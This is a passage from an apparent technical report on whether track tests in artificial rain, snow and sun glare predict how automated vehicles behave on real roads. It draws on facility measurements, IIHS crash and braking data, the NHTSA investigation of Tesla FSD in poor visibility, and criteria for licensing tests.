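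A test in natural snow, like the FHWA's in 2021, avoids these problems, but the team still has to record the snowfall. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026), which describes sensor tests in a British winter, calls measuring the weather one of the programme's biggest challenges. Conditions can vary widely over a short time and across a small site, so a single weather station beside a 200-metre track may not record the snow that was between the car and the dummy. Every instrument also has large uncertainties.

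Signs can be partly hidden without machinery, but the choice of cover affects how realistic the test is. Living leaves reflect a large share of near-infrared light, and many green paints and plastics don't, so an artificial branch that looks realistic in a camera image may not produce a realistic lidar signal. White paint lacks the depth and sparkle of snow and doesn't melt when a lamp warms it. The simplest solution is to use a freshly cut branch or real snow and photograph the sign before every run, since leaves wilt and snow slides.

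The objects the vehicle must detect are usually imitations as well. Perez and colleagues point out that makers train their sensors' software on real people and cars, while tracks use artificial ones with standardised reflective properties. The researchers therefore did not vary the targets' appearance in their track tests, because they could not have been sure that the sensors would still classify an altered dummy as a person. Similarly, if a car misses a dummy in a snow-covered coat, the snow may be responsible, or the coat may have made an already imperfect dummy less like a person.

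### How much rain falls when the dial says 50?

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, review how far artificial rain departs from its settings. Their figures for two of the facilities come from ROADVIEW, the European project on driving in bad weather:

| Facility | Setting, mm per hour | Measured average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA track | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
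| | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A vehicle tested at a setting of 50 mm per hour would have met a quarter more rain at PAVIN than at CARISSMA. Rainfall at CARISSMA also falls further short of the setting as the setting rises, so a graph of detection distance against the setting would understate how much heavy rain reduces detection distance.

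PAVIN's operators calculate the rate by dividing the flow of water from the pump by the area it falls on. At 50 mm per hour, the chamber's 165 square metres need 8,250 litres an hour. Water that runs down a wall counts towards the flow but never crosses a sensor's view, which might explain the shortfalls but not why the lowest setting gave too much.

Raisuddin and colleagues report that the average intensities on CARISSMA's track do match the settings. The disagreement may come from the area each team averaged over. At a setting of 10, Raisuddin and colleagues measured between 8 and 14 mm per hour over the first 80 metres but less than 2 beyond that, and they attribute the unevenness to wind. If the first 80 metres averaged 11 and the last 32 averaged 1, the whole 112 metres would average 8.1, so the teams could both be right. The unevenness still matters for a test, because one target on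 that track stood 109 metres from the sensors, and the last quarter of the laser's path to it was almost dry.

The track also has a fixed number of sprinklers, so heavier rain covers less road. The rain covers at most 112 metres of road at a setting of 10, 56 metres at 25 and 28 metres at 50. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would drive through the heaviest rain in 1.4 seconds.

Artificial rain can be accurate on average and still have other defects. At Jtown, most of Carballo and colleagues' lidars detected the water under the sprinklers as vertical pillars. Natural rain has no pillars, so a vehicle that brakes for one is reacting to the test equipment. This may also be why one of the FHWA's cars braked for the sprinklers in 2018. A licensing test with such rain could fail a good vehicle, or lead a maker to tune its software to ignore tall, thin objects in rain, which could include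 people.

Drop size and speed are harder to get right than the amount of rain. In nature, a drop 3 millimetres wide falls at about 8 metres per second, but starting from rest it has to fall nearly 8 metres to get close to that speed. From a 2.2-metre ceiling like PAVIN's, it would reach about 5.6 metres per second. Slower drops spend longer in the air, so the same rainfall rate would put over 40% more of them in front of the sensor. Nozzles can make up for this by spraying downwards, but high pressure also breaks the water into smaller drops. Engstle and Turrado Blanco list realistic drop sizes and fall speeds among the major requirements for AVL's hall.

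The nozzles used to make artificial rain can distort test results. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Montalban and colleagues (2021) exposed lidars to artificial rain at 20 to 120 mm per hour. The number of laser points on the target dropped as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting. Montalban and colleagues attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles between settings, which altered the sizes and pattern of the drops. Someone who looked only at the rates might wrongly conclude that lidar works better in the heaviest rain than in slightly lighter rain.

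Weihmayr and colleagues argue that for their purposes, reproducible rain matters far more than the difference between artificial and natural rain. That is reasonable for comparing two sensors, since both are tested in the same flawed rain. Even so, they had to leave one of their eight distances out when fitting their model, because an irregular patch of rain at 15 metres had distorted the measurements there. Reproducibility is not enough for a licence, because a repeatable test can give the same wrong result every time, and the authority needs to know how the vehicle will behave in real rain.

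### The Tongji method

Xia and colleagues, mostly at Tongji University in Shanghai, developed a method for identifying which natural rain an artificial shower resembles. They apply it to the path a car takes in a test rather than to the whole facility, because the rain may differ from one side of a lane to the other.

Researchers began with a library of natural rain. For a year, an instrument in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou measured the width and speed of raindrops as they crossed a laser beam. It collected more than 10,000 one-minute samples, in rain of up to 20 mm per hour. Each sample is a table that counts the drops in each combination of 32 size ranges and 32 speed ranges.

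The team then took the same measurements at 45 points under three nozzles of an indoor rain system, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. For each point, they averaged natural samples with a similar rainfall rate and compared the resulting table with the one for the artificial rain. The realism score is higher the more alike the tables are, and lower if the artificial rain includes drops that the natural rain lacks. The rain at some points came fairly close to nature, with larger drops falling faster, while at others it had a great many small, slow drops.

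The equivalent rainfall of a path is an average of the rates R at its points, weighted by their realism scores w:

R_eq = Σ(w × R) / Σw

The team takes the standard error of this average as the initial uncertainty and widens it if the path's realism is low. They then place a dummy 20 metres from a lidar in the artificial rain, count the laser points on it and measure how strongly they reflect. They compare both measurements with recordings of a similar dummy in natural rain, made with the same model of lidar and taken from a collection of 728. If the measurements fall outside the natural range, they widen the uncertainty again.

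The table gives the results for six parallel paths, all at one setting that the facility calls drizzle.

| Path | Plain average, mm per hour | Equivalent rainfall | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

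The average rainfall rate varied from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour within a strip narrower than a traffic lane, so two vehicles passing through the same drizzle a metre apart could meet very different rain. Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, which have the narrowest uncertainties and a lidar response close to that in natural rain. Path V has the most realistic drops, but the lidar recorded more points on the dummy there than it does in natural rain.

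The recommendation of Path VI is weaker than it looks because the team calculated its rain from Paths IV and V, which lie on either side of it. Averaging the rain on two uneven paths tends to give a more even result, so some of Path VI's steadiness may come from the averaging.

The weighting is also open to question. Suppose rain falls at 5 mm per hour along half of the laser's path, with a realism score of 0.8, and at 15 mm per hour along the other half, with a score of 0.2. The equivalent rainfall is then 7 mm per hour, although the plain average is 10. The formula gives less weight to the unrealistic half, but the laser still passes through it. The comparison with natural lidar recordings is meant to reveal such problems, and is probably the most valuable step for a licensing test.

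So far, the method covers one lidar, one distance and light to fairly heavy rain. It has no samples of natural rain above 20 mm per hour, so it could not assess most of the settings at Jtown or PAVIN. It also sets no minimum score, so it would be hard to say whether 0.43 is realistic enough. But it gives testers a better figure to report than the rainfall rate set on the equipment.

### What the same check would measure for snow and glare

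A snow version would need more than drop sizes and speeds. A raindrop's size largely determines how fast it falls and how much light it blocks, but two snowflakes of the same width can differ in both. ICE GENESIS's *Calibration methodology for snow test facility* (2024) covers particle size and shape, the mix of ice and liquid water, the mass of ice in the air, and snow density. Nearly all of these matter for road vehicles too. Shape affects how much laser light a flake scatters, and liquid water affects how well snow sticks to a sensor cover. A companion document, ICE GENESIS's *Target Requirements Test Facilities Snow* (2024), also covers test duration, which matters when snow builds up slowly on a sensor.

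*Snow Particle Characterization. Part A* (2023) presents detailed measurements of snow crystals from the winter of 2020/21, which could be the start of a library of natural snow. Aircraft researchers collected the measurements to model how snow builds up on surfaces, so someone would still have to record how lidars, cameras and radars respond in such snow. Useful measures would include the number of false points close to the lidar, the number of points it still records on a dummy at several distances, and the weight of snow that sticks to a sensor cover each minute. Boisson-Kouznetzoff and Palier's comparison covers only the snow itself, so it does not show whether a lidar would respond to the two kinds of snow in the same way.

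The physical measurements for glare are simpler: the light reaching the lens, the lamp's width and height, its output at the lidar's wavelength, and the light on the rest of the scene. Engineers could then park the same car facing the lamp and, on a clear evening, facing the sun. They would compare how many pixels saturate, how much contrast a test chart loses at various angles from the light, and how far away the car detects a dummy.

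As with rain, how close the staging comes to nature would depend on the path. A lamp five metres above the camera stays within one degree of the angle of a sun 10° above the horizon only while the car is between 32 and 26 metres away, which lasts 0.3 seconds at 20 metres per second. A lamp on a mast 20 metres above the camera would stay within the same limits from 126 metres to 103, or for just over a second. It would need an intensity of more than 500 million candelas to deliver 40,000 lux from there, about one and a half times that of Jtown's lamp. A lamp fixed to the car would keep its angle at any speed, but the road and the pedestrian ahead would look as they do on an ordinary day.

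## Do track results predict what happens on real roads?

Even a perfect lamp or snow machine reproduces only the sun or the snow. The rest of the track, with its fresh paint, clean car and foam pedestrian, still differs from a public road. Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the test:

- The ranking transfers if a vehicle that does better than another on the track also does better on the road.
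- The failure rate transfers if a vehicle that misses 5% of pedestrians in glare on the track misses about 5% in similar glare on the road.
- The kind of failure transfers if the same thing goes wrong in both places. The FHWA's camera car, for example, apparently followed the edges of the ploughed snow instead of the lane, and it would probably do so on a ploughed street too.

A kind of failure seen on the track will also occur on the road as long as its cause is present there. Track tests can also rank cars correctly despite large errors in their failure rates, if the errors affect every car alike. For example, the ranking is still right if every car fails half as often on the track as on the road. Failure rates are the hardest to predict, because everything that influences them has to match road conditions. Evidence from public roads supports fairly well the use of track tests to predict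 kinds of failure, but gives good reason to distrust the failure rates they produce. There is surprisingly little evidence on rankings.

### Six differences between a track and a road

| On the track | Failure rate | Ranking | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One difficulty at a time | Usually too low | Favours vehicles that cope badly with combinations | Misses failures that need two conditions at once |
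| Clean sensors | Too low | Hides differences between heaters, wipers and washers | Misses the effects of partial blockage |
| A known layout | Too low | Favours makers that have practised there | Misses the effects of an out-of-date map |
| Soft targets | Too high or too low | Favours sensors that happen to recognise the dummy | Adds failures that only a dummy causes |
| Low speeds | Too low | Hides differences in detection distance | Misses late detection |
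| Older software | Too high or too low | May change with the next update | Includes faults that an update has fixed, and misses new ones |

A vehicle can pass a test in each of two conditions and still fail when they occur together. For example, a sign might be twice as bright as its surroundings in clear air, but only 9% brighter in glare from a low sun and 64% brighter in spray from a lorry. A vehicle that needs a difference of 8% would detect the sign in either glare or spray. In both together, the difference would drop to roughly 0.64 × 9%, or about 6%, and the vehicle would miss the sign. Spray and a low sun often occur together, because the sun can come out while the road is still wet.

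Tests at low speeds miss failures because stopping distance grows faster than speed. Suppose glare cuts the distance at which a car detects a pedestrian from 80 metres to 40, and the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h it stops in about 14 metres, so it passes with or without glare. At 80 km/h it needs about 46 metres, so it hits the pedestrian in glare but not in ordinary light.

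The choice of test speed can also change how cars rank. *Study on Performance Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Emergency Braking System* describes staged tests on dry pavement in which a Tesla Model Y could avoid collisions at up to 35 km/h and a Volvo S90 at up to 45 km/h. Both cars would have passed a test at 30 km/h, only the Volvo would have passed at 40 km/h, and both would probably have failed at 60 km/h.

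Nobody can be sure which way soft targets, such as inflatable dummies, distort test results. In the Duke study, one car model failed to detect an inflatable dummy in all 120 runs. Its software may be poor at detecting pedestrians in general, or only inflatable dummies. Another model that relies more on radar might do better or worse depending on how strongly the dummy reflects radio waves, so the choice of dummy could change how the cars rank.

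A track layout known in advance mostly helps the vehicle. The FHWA's lidar prototype followed a path that engineers had programmed for that track. This was reasonable in a study of lane keeping, but it did not test how the vehicle would handle unexpected situations. A maker that expects a licensing test at a particular site could survey every kerb there, and a good result would then be weak evidence of how the vehicle would perform on a street that the maker's last survey missed.

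Software updates affect some track results more than others. An update can't recover detail from a saturated pixel, so a failure caused by saturation will probably persist until the maker changes the camera. But an update that changes the threshold for reporting a pedestrian could alter the failure rate of a whole fleet overnight.

### Running the same vehicle in both places

The most direct way to measure how well track results predict road results is to run the same vehicle, with the same version of its software, on a road and on a track in matched conditions. A team could choose a stop sign on a public road that faces the setting sun and record the sun's height, the car's speed and the distance at which the car detects the sign. It would then recreate the approach to the sign on the track and repeat the runs with the sun at the same height.

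With several vehicles, the team could also check whether they rank in the same order on the track and the road. Five cars make ten pairs. If nine pairs keep their order and one is reversed, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and about 0 if the track order is no better than a guess.

In 2022, the Duke researchers had most of what they needed to test whether track results predict road results. They drove the same six cars on a public motorway and on a closed track. But they counted alerts on the motorway and pedestrian detections on the track, so the two sets of results have no measure in common.

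Researchers have made closer comparisons between simulators and roads. In an experiment that Xia and colleagues describe, Daza and colleagues ran the same planning and control system in a driving simulator and on a real road. They compared signals such as the steering angle and how far the car strayed sideways, partly using Pearson's correlation. This measure ignores scale, so it would be a perfect 1 even if the simulated car always strayed exactly half as far as the real one. A high correlation is therefore evidence that a car goes wrong at the same moments in both places, but not that it goes wrong by the same amount. Anyone who compares detection distances on a track and a road should report the average difference as well as the correlation.

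The choice of measure can also change what people predict from a test. Xia and colleagues cite two lidar experiments in artificial rain. In one, Kim and colleagues found that lidar readings of road materials worsened steadily as the rain increased to 50 mm per hour. In the other, Choe and colleagues tested lidar in a dark room at 20 to 40 mm per hour. The echoes weakened, but the number of points on the target depended mainly on distance and angle, and hardly on the rain. A maker that only counted points in Choe's experiment might expect no trouble on a wet motorway, where distant cars return much weaker echoes even without rain.

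Track and road results for uncovered speed limit signs can be roughly compared, although they come from different cars. On the track in Zagreb, cars displayed the correct limit in 85% of cases. On British roads, Thatcham's three cars were right at 74% to 90% of limit changes. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Thatcham's cars were probably newer and could use maps, which should have helped them, but they also faced any dirty, faded or overgrown signs along the route.

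### Braking ratings and crash rates

There is much more data on automatic braking, because test organisations have rated it on tracks for years while police and insurers recorded crashes. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars whose automatic braking can detect pedestrians had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes than cars without it. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 30% lower. The researchers found no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

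*Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* used two methods. The first compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year for cars with and without the system, using models on which it was optional. The second, called quasi-induced exposure, compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect. Suppose that for every 1,000 of these unaffected crashes, cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes and cars with it have 73. The system then appears to prevent 27% of pedestrian crashes. This method does not need mileage data, because extra driving raises both counts. The estimate could still be wrong if people who pay for the option are also more careful around pedestrians.

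A system that prevents 27% of pedestrian crashes overall can still prevent none on unlit roads at night. If a quarter of pedestrian crashes happened on those roads, for example, the system would have to prevent 36% of the others to average 27%.

Track ratings did not reveal this because IIHS had been running its pedestrian test in daylight. *The Pedestrian Problem* (Aylor, 2022), a set of IIHS slides, reports that 54% of models were rated "superior", the top rating, in 2022, up from 21% in 2019. Another 30% were rated "advanced", only 4% had a "basic" rating or no credit, and the rest had no such system. The test had therefore also become much less able to distinguish good systems from mediocre ones.

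IIHS introduced a night test of pedestrian autobrake in August 2022. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 4 of the first 23 vehicles (17%) were rated superior and 7 advanced. The other 12 received a basic rating or no credit. The 23 were all midsize cars, midsize SUVs and small pickups, so they are not a fair sample of the models in Aylor's figures, but that probably doesn't explain a drop as large as the one from 54% to 17%.

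Claims Journal (2022) reports that vehicles in the middle of the ranking mostly avoided the dummy at the lower speeds with their high beams on, but struggled with low beams. Vehicles that earned no credit hit the dummy in several scenarios after slowing little or not at all, whichever beams they used.

When IIHS turned off the lights on the track, many cars failed, and the system had also made no difference to crashes on dark roads. This is good evidence that a kind of failure seen on the track can also occur on real roads. It is weaker evidence that track tests can predict crashes, because IIHS published the crash results six months before the track results. The cars also differed, because crash records take years to build up and mostly concern older models.

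Cars' daylight ratings did not predict how well they performed in the dark, so there is little reason to expect a rating from a test with the sun behind the car to hold in snow or with the sun in front.

The crash study also does not show whether cars rated superior have fewer crashes than cars rated advanced, because it only compared cars that had the system with cars that did not. Aylor mentions that Subaru's EyeSight system reduced pedestrian-related insurance claims by 35%, but this figure cannot be compared with the 27% for crashes, because claims and police reports cover different events.

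Failure rates on a track seem to be poor predictors of failure rates on real roads. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, a review, found that automatic braking prevented 27% to 46% of relevant crashes in studies of real crash data, but 40% to 72% in simulations. According to the review, simulations estimate what the system could achieve in ideal conditions, while the real benefit depends on the roads, on driving style and on how often people use the system. A track test uses a real car, unlike a simulation, but it shares several of those ideal conditions, so its pass rate probably also overstates the benefit.

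None of these figures separates out rain or snow, and crash data from those conditions would be harder to interpret. Police may record that it was snowing, but they can rarely tell how much snow was on a radar cover or whether the system had switched itself off. People also drive less and more slowly in a snowstorm.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) notes that these systems have improved in standardised tests, but that low light and high-visibility clothing may still cause problems on real roads. The effect of clothing is easy to overlook because a standard test dummy always wears the same outfit.

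### The Tesla investigation

The most detailed public record of automated steering and braking in glare comes from a US defect investigation. On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one crash, a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another led to a reported injury.

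On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. By then it had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. The inquiry had grown to cover 3,203,754 vehicles.

NHTSA had also narrowed the alleged defect. In 2024 it was asking whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, but by 2026 it was focusing on whether FSD's degradation detection recognized poor visibility and warned the driver in time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers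 revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla introduced this degradation detection when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted a report on it in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

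In April 2025, Tesla also told investors that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests software that works from the sensor's raw light readings. Such software could preserve detail that ordinary image processing throws away, but it could not undo flare, which arises in the lens.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them ask for what a track test would measure:

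- the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time between an obscuring condition coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert to the driver, and the system switching off;
- any kinds of poor visibility that the system cannot recognise.

If Tesla has no such distances, NHTSA will accept comparable test data or, if it has none either, an explanation of how performance should differ from the ideal. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and asked whether various public statements were accurate, including a Tesla post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

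Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those for test records and crash details. Tesla still had to supply the detection distances by the August deadline. This memo appears to be the latest public step in the case. The distances may stay secret even if Tesla has supplied them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier answer, so the agency published none of it.

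A track test could have found much of this before the crashes. Testers would place a soft dummy car beyond a stretch of low sun or a cloud of dust, let the test car drive into it from clear conditions, and record when the alert came and how far away the dummy was. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the driver needs three seconds to respond, and the brakes then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. The car covers 60 metres before the driver brakes and about 29 more before it stops, so the alert has to come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach the dummy. An alert immediately before impact would fail by a wide margin, and a handful of runs would reveal it.

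The FHWA's track tests had exposed a similar weakness in early 2021, when the camera car kept steering after it drove from a clear road into snow. Together with the night tests of automatic braking, this result is the best reason to believe that the kinds of failure seen on tracks also happen on real roads.

A track test could not have shown how real drivers would respond. A test driver knows that something is about to happen, while an owner may have used FSD for months without trouble and read that it works in all conditions. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. The three seconds in the example could easily be too little time for such drivers to react.

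Track tests could not have predicted the number of crashes, and nobody can work out a failure rate from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for the mileage in glare or dust, which would be needed to calculate a failure rate for those conditions.

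A track test of degradation detection should also include runs with nothing in the way. A system that treats every bright patch as a hazard would pass all the runs with a dummy, then brake for no reason on the road. NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas on the day it sent its questions about FSD. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. Makers still have a reason to reduce false alarms, but doing so can make the system slower to react to real hazards, a trade-off NHTSA has asked Tesla about.

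### From winter courses to driverless service

A robotaxi company that wants to operate in snow can build evidence in stages. It starts on a closed course, where engineers can let the vehicle skid or lose its lane without endangering anyone. It then moves to snowy public roads with a specialist behind the wheel who can take over. It removes the specialist only after that, perhaps at first with employees as passengers and only in light snow.

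A company still developing its cars' ability to drive in snow, as Waymo was in 2025, can run them without drivers through a dry January and take them off the road when a storm arrives.

The supervised stage is a good time to test whether the kinds of failure seen on the track also occur on real roads, because the same vehicle and software can run on both within days. If the vehicle loses its position in slush on the track, the company can check whether specialists take over in slush on the road. If they take over for a reason that never came up on the track, engineers can stage that situation there and look for the cause.

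The number of times a specialist supervising the car takes over is an unreliable measure of how often the car would fail on its own. A specialist who grabs the wheel as the car drifts towards a snowbank may have prevented a crash, or the car may have been about to correct itself. The company can estimate what would have happened by replaying the moment in simulation, but the result depends on how well the simulator models snow. Cautious specialists also take over more often than relaxed ones, so two companies with equally good vehicles could report very different numbers of interventions.

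Mileage is also hard to interpret, particularly when the vehicles drive as slowly as those in the Finnish pilot. Even a driverless service's crash record can make it look safer in snow than it is. If the service runs on 80 of a winter's 100 snowy days and stops on the worst 20, its record covers only the milder days. To judge a record in snow, an authority would need to know how heavy the snow was, how fast the vehicles drove, whether anyone on board could intervene, and how often the company suspended the service.

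### Weighting track results by exposure

Someone who wants a single failure rate for the road has to combine the results from different track conditions. The natural method is to weight each condition's failure rate f by its share w of the situations that the vehicle will meet:

P = Σ(w × f)

The figures in this example are invented. Two vehicles, A and B, take track tests of pedestrian detection in four conditions. The authority estimates what share of pedestrian encounters on public roads happens in each condition.

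| Condition | Share of encounters | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 96.9% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Low sun ahead, dry road | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Falling snow | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Low sun ahead, wet road | 0.1% | 40% | 10% |

Vehicle A would miss 9.0 pedestrians in every 10,000 encounters, and B would miss 12.8. A looks clearly safer.

Now suppose that low sun on a wet road actually accounts for 0.3% of encounters instead of 0.1%, and a clear view for 96.7%. A would then miss 17.0 pedestrians in 10,000, almost twice as many as before, and B would miss 14.8. B would now be the safer vehicle, although neither vehicle has changed. B becomes safer than A once low sun on a wet road makes up more than about 0.23% of encounters. If a car drives 2,000 hours a year and meets pedestrians at a steady rate, the difference between 0.1% and 0.3% is four hours of driving a year.

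An error in a weight matters in proportion to how much worse the vehicle does in that condition than in a clear view. If an authority moves a share Δw from clear view to another condition, the total changes by

ΔP = Δw × (f − f_clear)

For A, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the share for low sun on a wet road adds 8 missed pedestrians per 10,000. The same error in the share for low sun on a dry road adds only 0.2. An authority therefore most needs to know the frequency of the rare conditions in which a vehicle does badly, which is also the hardest to measure.

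Weather records would help only partly, because they include sunshine and rainfall but not whether the road was still wet and pointed at the sun. Recordings from cars are better, though they depend on when and where people drove. In Gray and colleagues' video from Orlando, a sign and sun glare appeared together about 0.75% of the time. That figure could be far too high for a city with cloudier evenings, and it concerns signs, not pedestrians. The share of driving time spent in glare can also differ from the share of encounters with pedestrians that happen in glare. In winter the sun is low when many people walk to work or school, so a vehicle may meet more pedestrians per minute in glare than at noon.

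The weights differ from place to place, so a single failure rate for a vehicle means little without the weights used to calculate it. A test organisation could publish the rate for each condition separately, with its margin of error, and let each authority apply its own weights. An authority that cannot tell whether a condition's share of driving is 0.1% or 0.3% should calculate the total for both. If the choice changes which vehicle looks safer, as it does here, the authority needs better data on how much driving happens in that condition before it relies on the ranking.

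## Which conditions should be reproduced before licensing?

A licensing authority has to choose which conditions to reproduce, because the sun is low for only an hour or two at each end of the day and natural snow may lie on a track for just a few weeks a year. The strongest candidates are pedestrians and traffic lights in front of a low sun, stop signs covered by leaves or snow, lane markings buried under snow, heavy snowfall, and sensors partly blocked by ice. Supervised driving on public roads is a better way to study light snowfall and overgrown speed-limit signs. Every vehicle also needs a test of how it responds when snow begins, even if its operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow.

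### Five criteria

Euro NCAP's working group took three years to develop the variations it added to its crash-avoidance tests for 2026. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, gives three criteria for choosing them. A variation had to matter in real crashes, challenge current systems, and be repeatable in a test.

A licence needs slightly different criteria. A rating is meant to separate good cars from mediocre ones, so a test that every car passes is useless for it. A licence is meant to keep unsafe vehicles off the road, so an authority may want to keep a test that nearly every vehicle passes, in case the next one fails. A licensing test must also be realistic as well as repeatable. An authority could ask:

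- How often will the vehicle meet the condition within its ODD?
- How much harm could a miss do?
- Have vehicles already failed in this condition?
- Can testers stage it faithfully?
- Would a track result add anything to evidence from roads and simulation?

The choice of test conditions has to account for both frequency and harm. Suppose a vehicle passes 50 hidden speed-limit signs for every hidden stop sign, but missing a stop sign is 1,000 times as likely to injure someone as missing a speed-limit sign. Hidden stop signs would then account for 20 times as many injuries.

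A known failure is a good reason to include a condition, but a condition shouldn't be left out just because no failure is known. The Duke researchers, for example, did not test for missed pedestrians in low sun, so they found none.

Euro NCAP's approach suits a licence least on the last question. According to Perez and colleagues, carmakers that submit public-road data on weather, dirt and ice have to show that the function is available. That means the system has not switched itself off, which is weaker than showing that it would brake for a child. Testers cannot put even a dummy in the path of a car on a public road in a snowstorm, so track tests add most here. Road data is also easier to collect for a carmaker with thousands of cars on sale than for a company applying for its first licence.

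The variations also add little to the rating. Palao and colleagues report that about 80% of the score for frontal and lane-departure collisions comes from the standard tests, and only about 10% from added difficulties such as glare. A car can therefore score well overall while failing in glare. That is tolerable in a consumer rating but not in a licence to drive without a human.

### Snow and sun in crash records

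More than 70% of American roads are in regions that get over five inches of snow a year, according to FHWA's *Snow and Ice*. The table gives annual averages for 2019 to 2023 from FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* and death rates calculated from those averages.

| Conditions at the time | Crashes | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or mist | 574,047 | 2,810 | 4.9 |
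| Snow, sleet, hail or freezing rain | about 132,000 | 407 | 3.1 |
| Fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow | 32,871 | 488 | 14.8 |
| All conditions | 6,035,000 | about 42,000 | 7.0 |

The FHWA's count of 219,942 crashes in snow, sleet, hail and freezing rain is probably a mistake. It would be 30% of the 744,911 crashes in bad weather, but the FHWA gives the share as 18%. Subtracting the other categories from the total leaves about 132,000 crashes, which is consistent with the 18% share.

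Crashes in snow are less deadly than average, probably because drivers slow down, but crashes in poor visibility are about twice as deadly as average. The poor-visibility group includes blowing snow, although these figures don't separate out the deaths it caused. This is some reason to give heavy, blinding snow more weight than its frequency suggests. Crash counts also understate the risk per trip in heavy snow, because it reduces motorway traffic by 30 to 44%.

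These figures leave out crashes on snowy roads after the snow has stopped falling. An older table for 2005 to 2014, in FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, included slippery roads and attributed 22% of all crashes to weather, compared with 12% in the newer count. FHWA's page on snow and ice, which gives no years, puts deaths at over 1,300 a year on snowy, slushy or icy roads and nearly 900 during snowfall or sleet. The two groups overlap, but lying snow seems to matter at least as much as falling snow. An authority that used only the newer table would underrate the problem of lane markings, which can stay buried for days after a storm.

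Estimates for sun glare vary much more. *Researchers explore actions of drivers in response to glare* (2023), from the British optometrists' association (AOP), gives around 3,000 American crashes a year, a third of the 9,000 in the government report that Gray and colleagues cite. Both figures could be far too low. According to IIHS's *Headlight complaints abound, but glare-related crashes haven’t increased*, police in 11 states listed glare as a factor in just under 150,000 of about 24 million crashes, or 0.6%. If that share held nationwide, glare would be a factor in nearly 38,000 crashes a year. These figures include headlamp glare, but only a small fraction of the glare crashes happened at night, so the sun probably caused most of them.

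*Statistical Assessment of the Glare Issue* (Choi and Singh, 2005) covers American crashes in clear weather from 2000 to 2003. Glare, again from the sun or headlamps, had obscured the view of 1% of the drivers. Of these drivers, 39% crashed between 6 and 9 am, compared with 12% of drivers with a clear view. They were also more often in angle collisions (45% against 36%), which typically happen at junctions. The research AOP describes on sun-glare crashes in Florida from 2014 to 2017 also links glare to running red lights and stop signs. Both findings support including traffic lights and stop signs in low-sun tests, as well as pedestrians.

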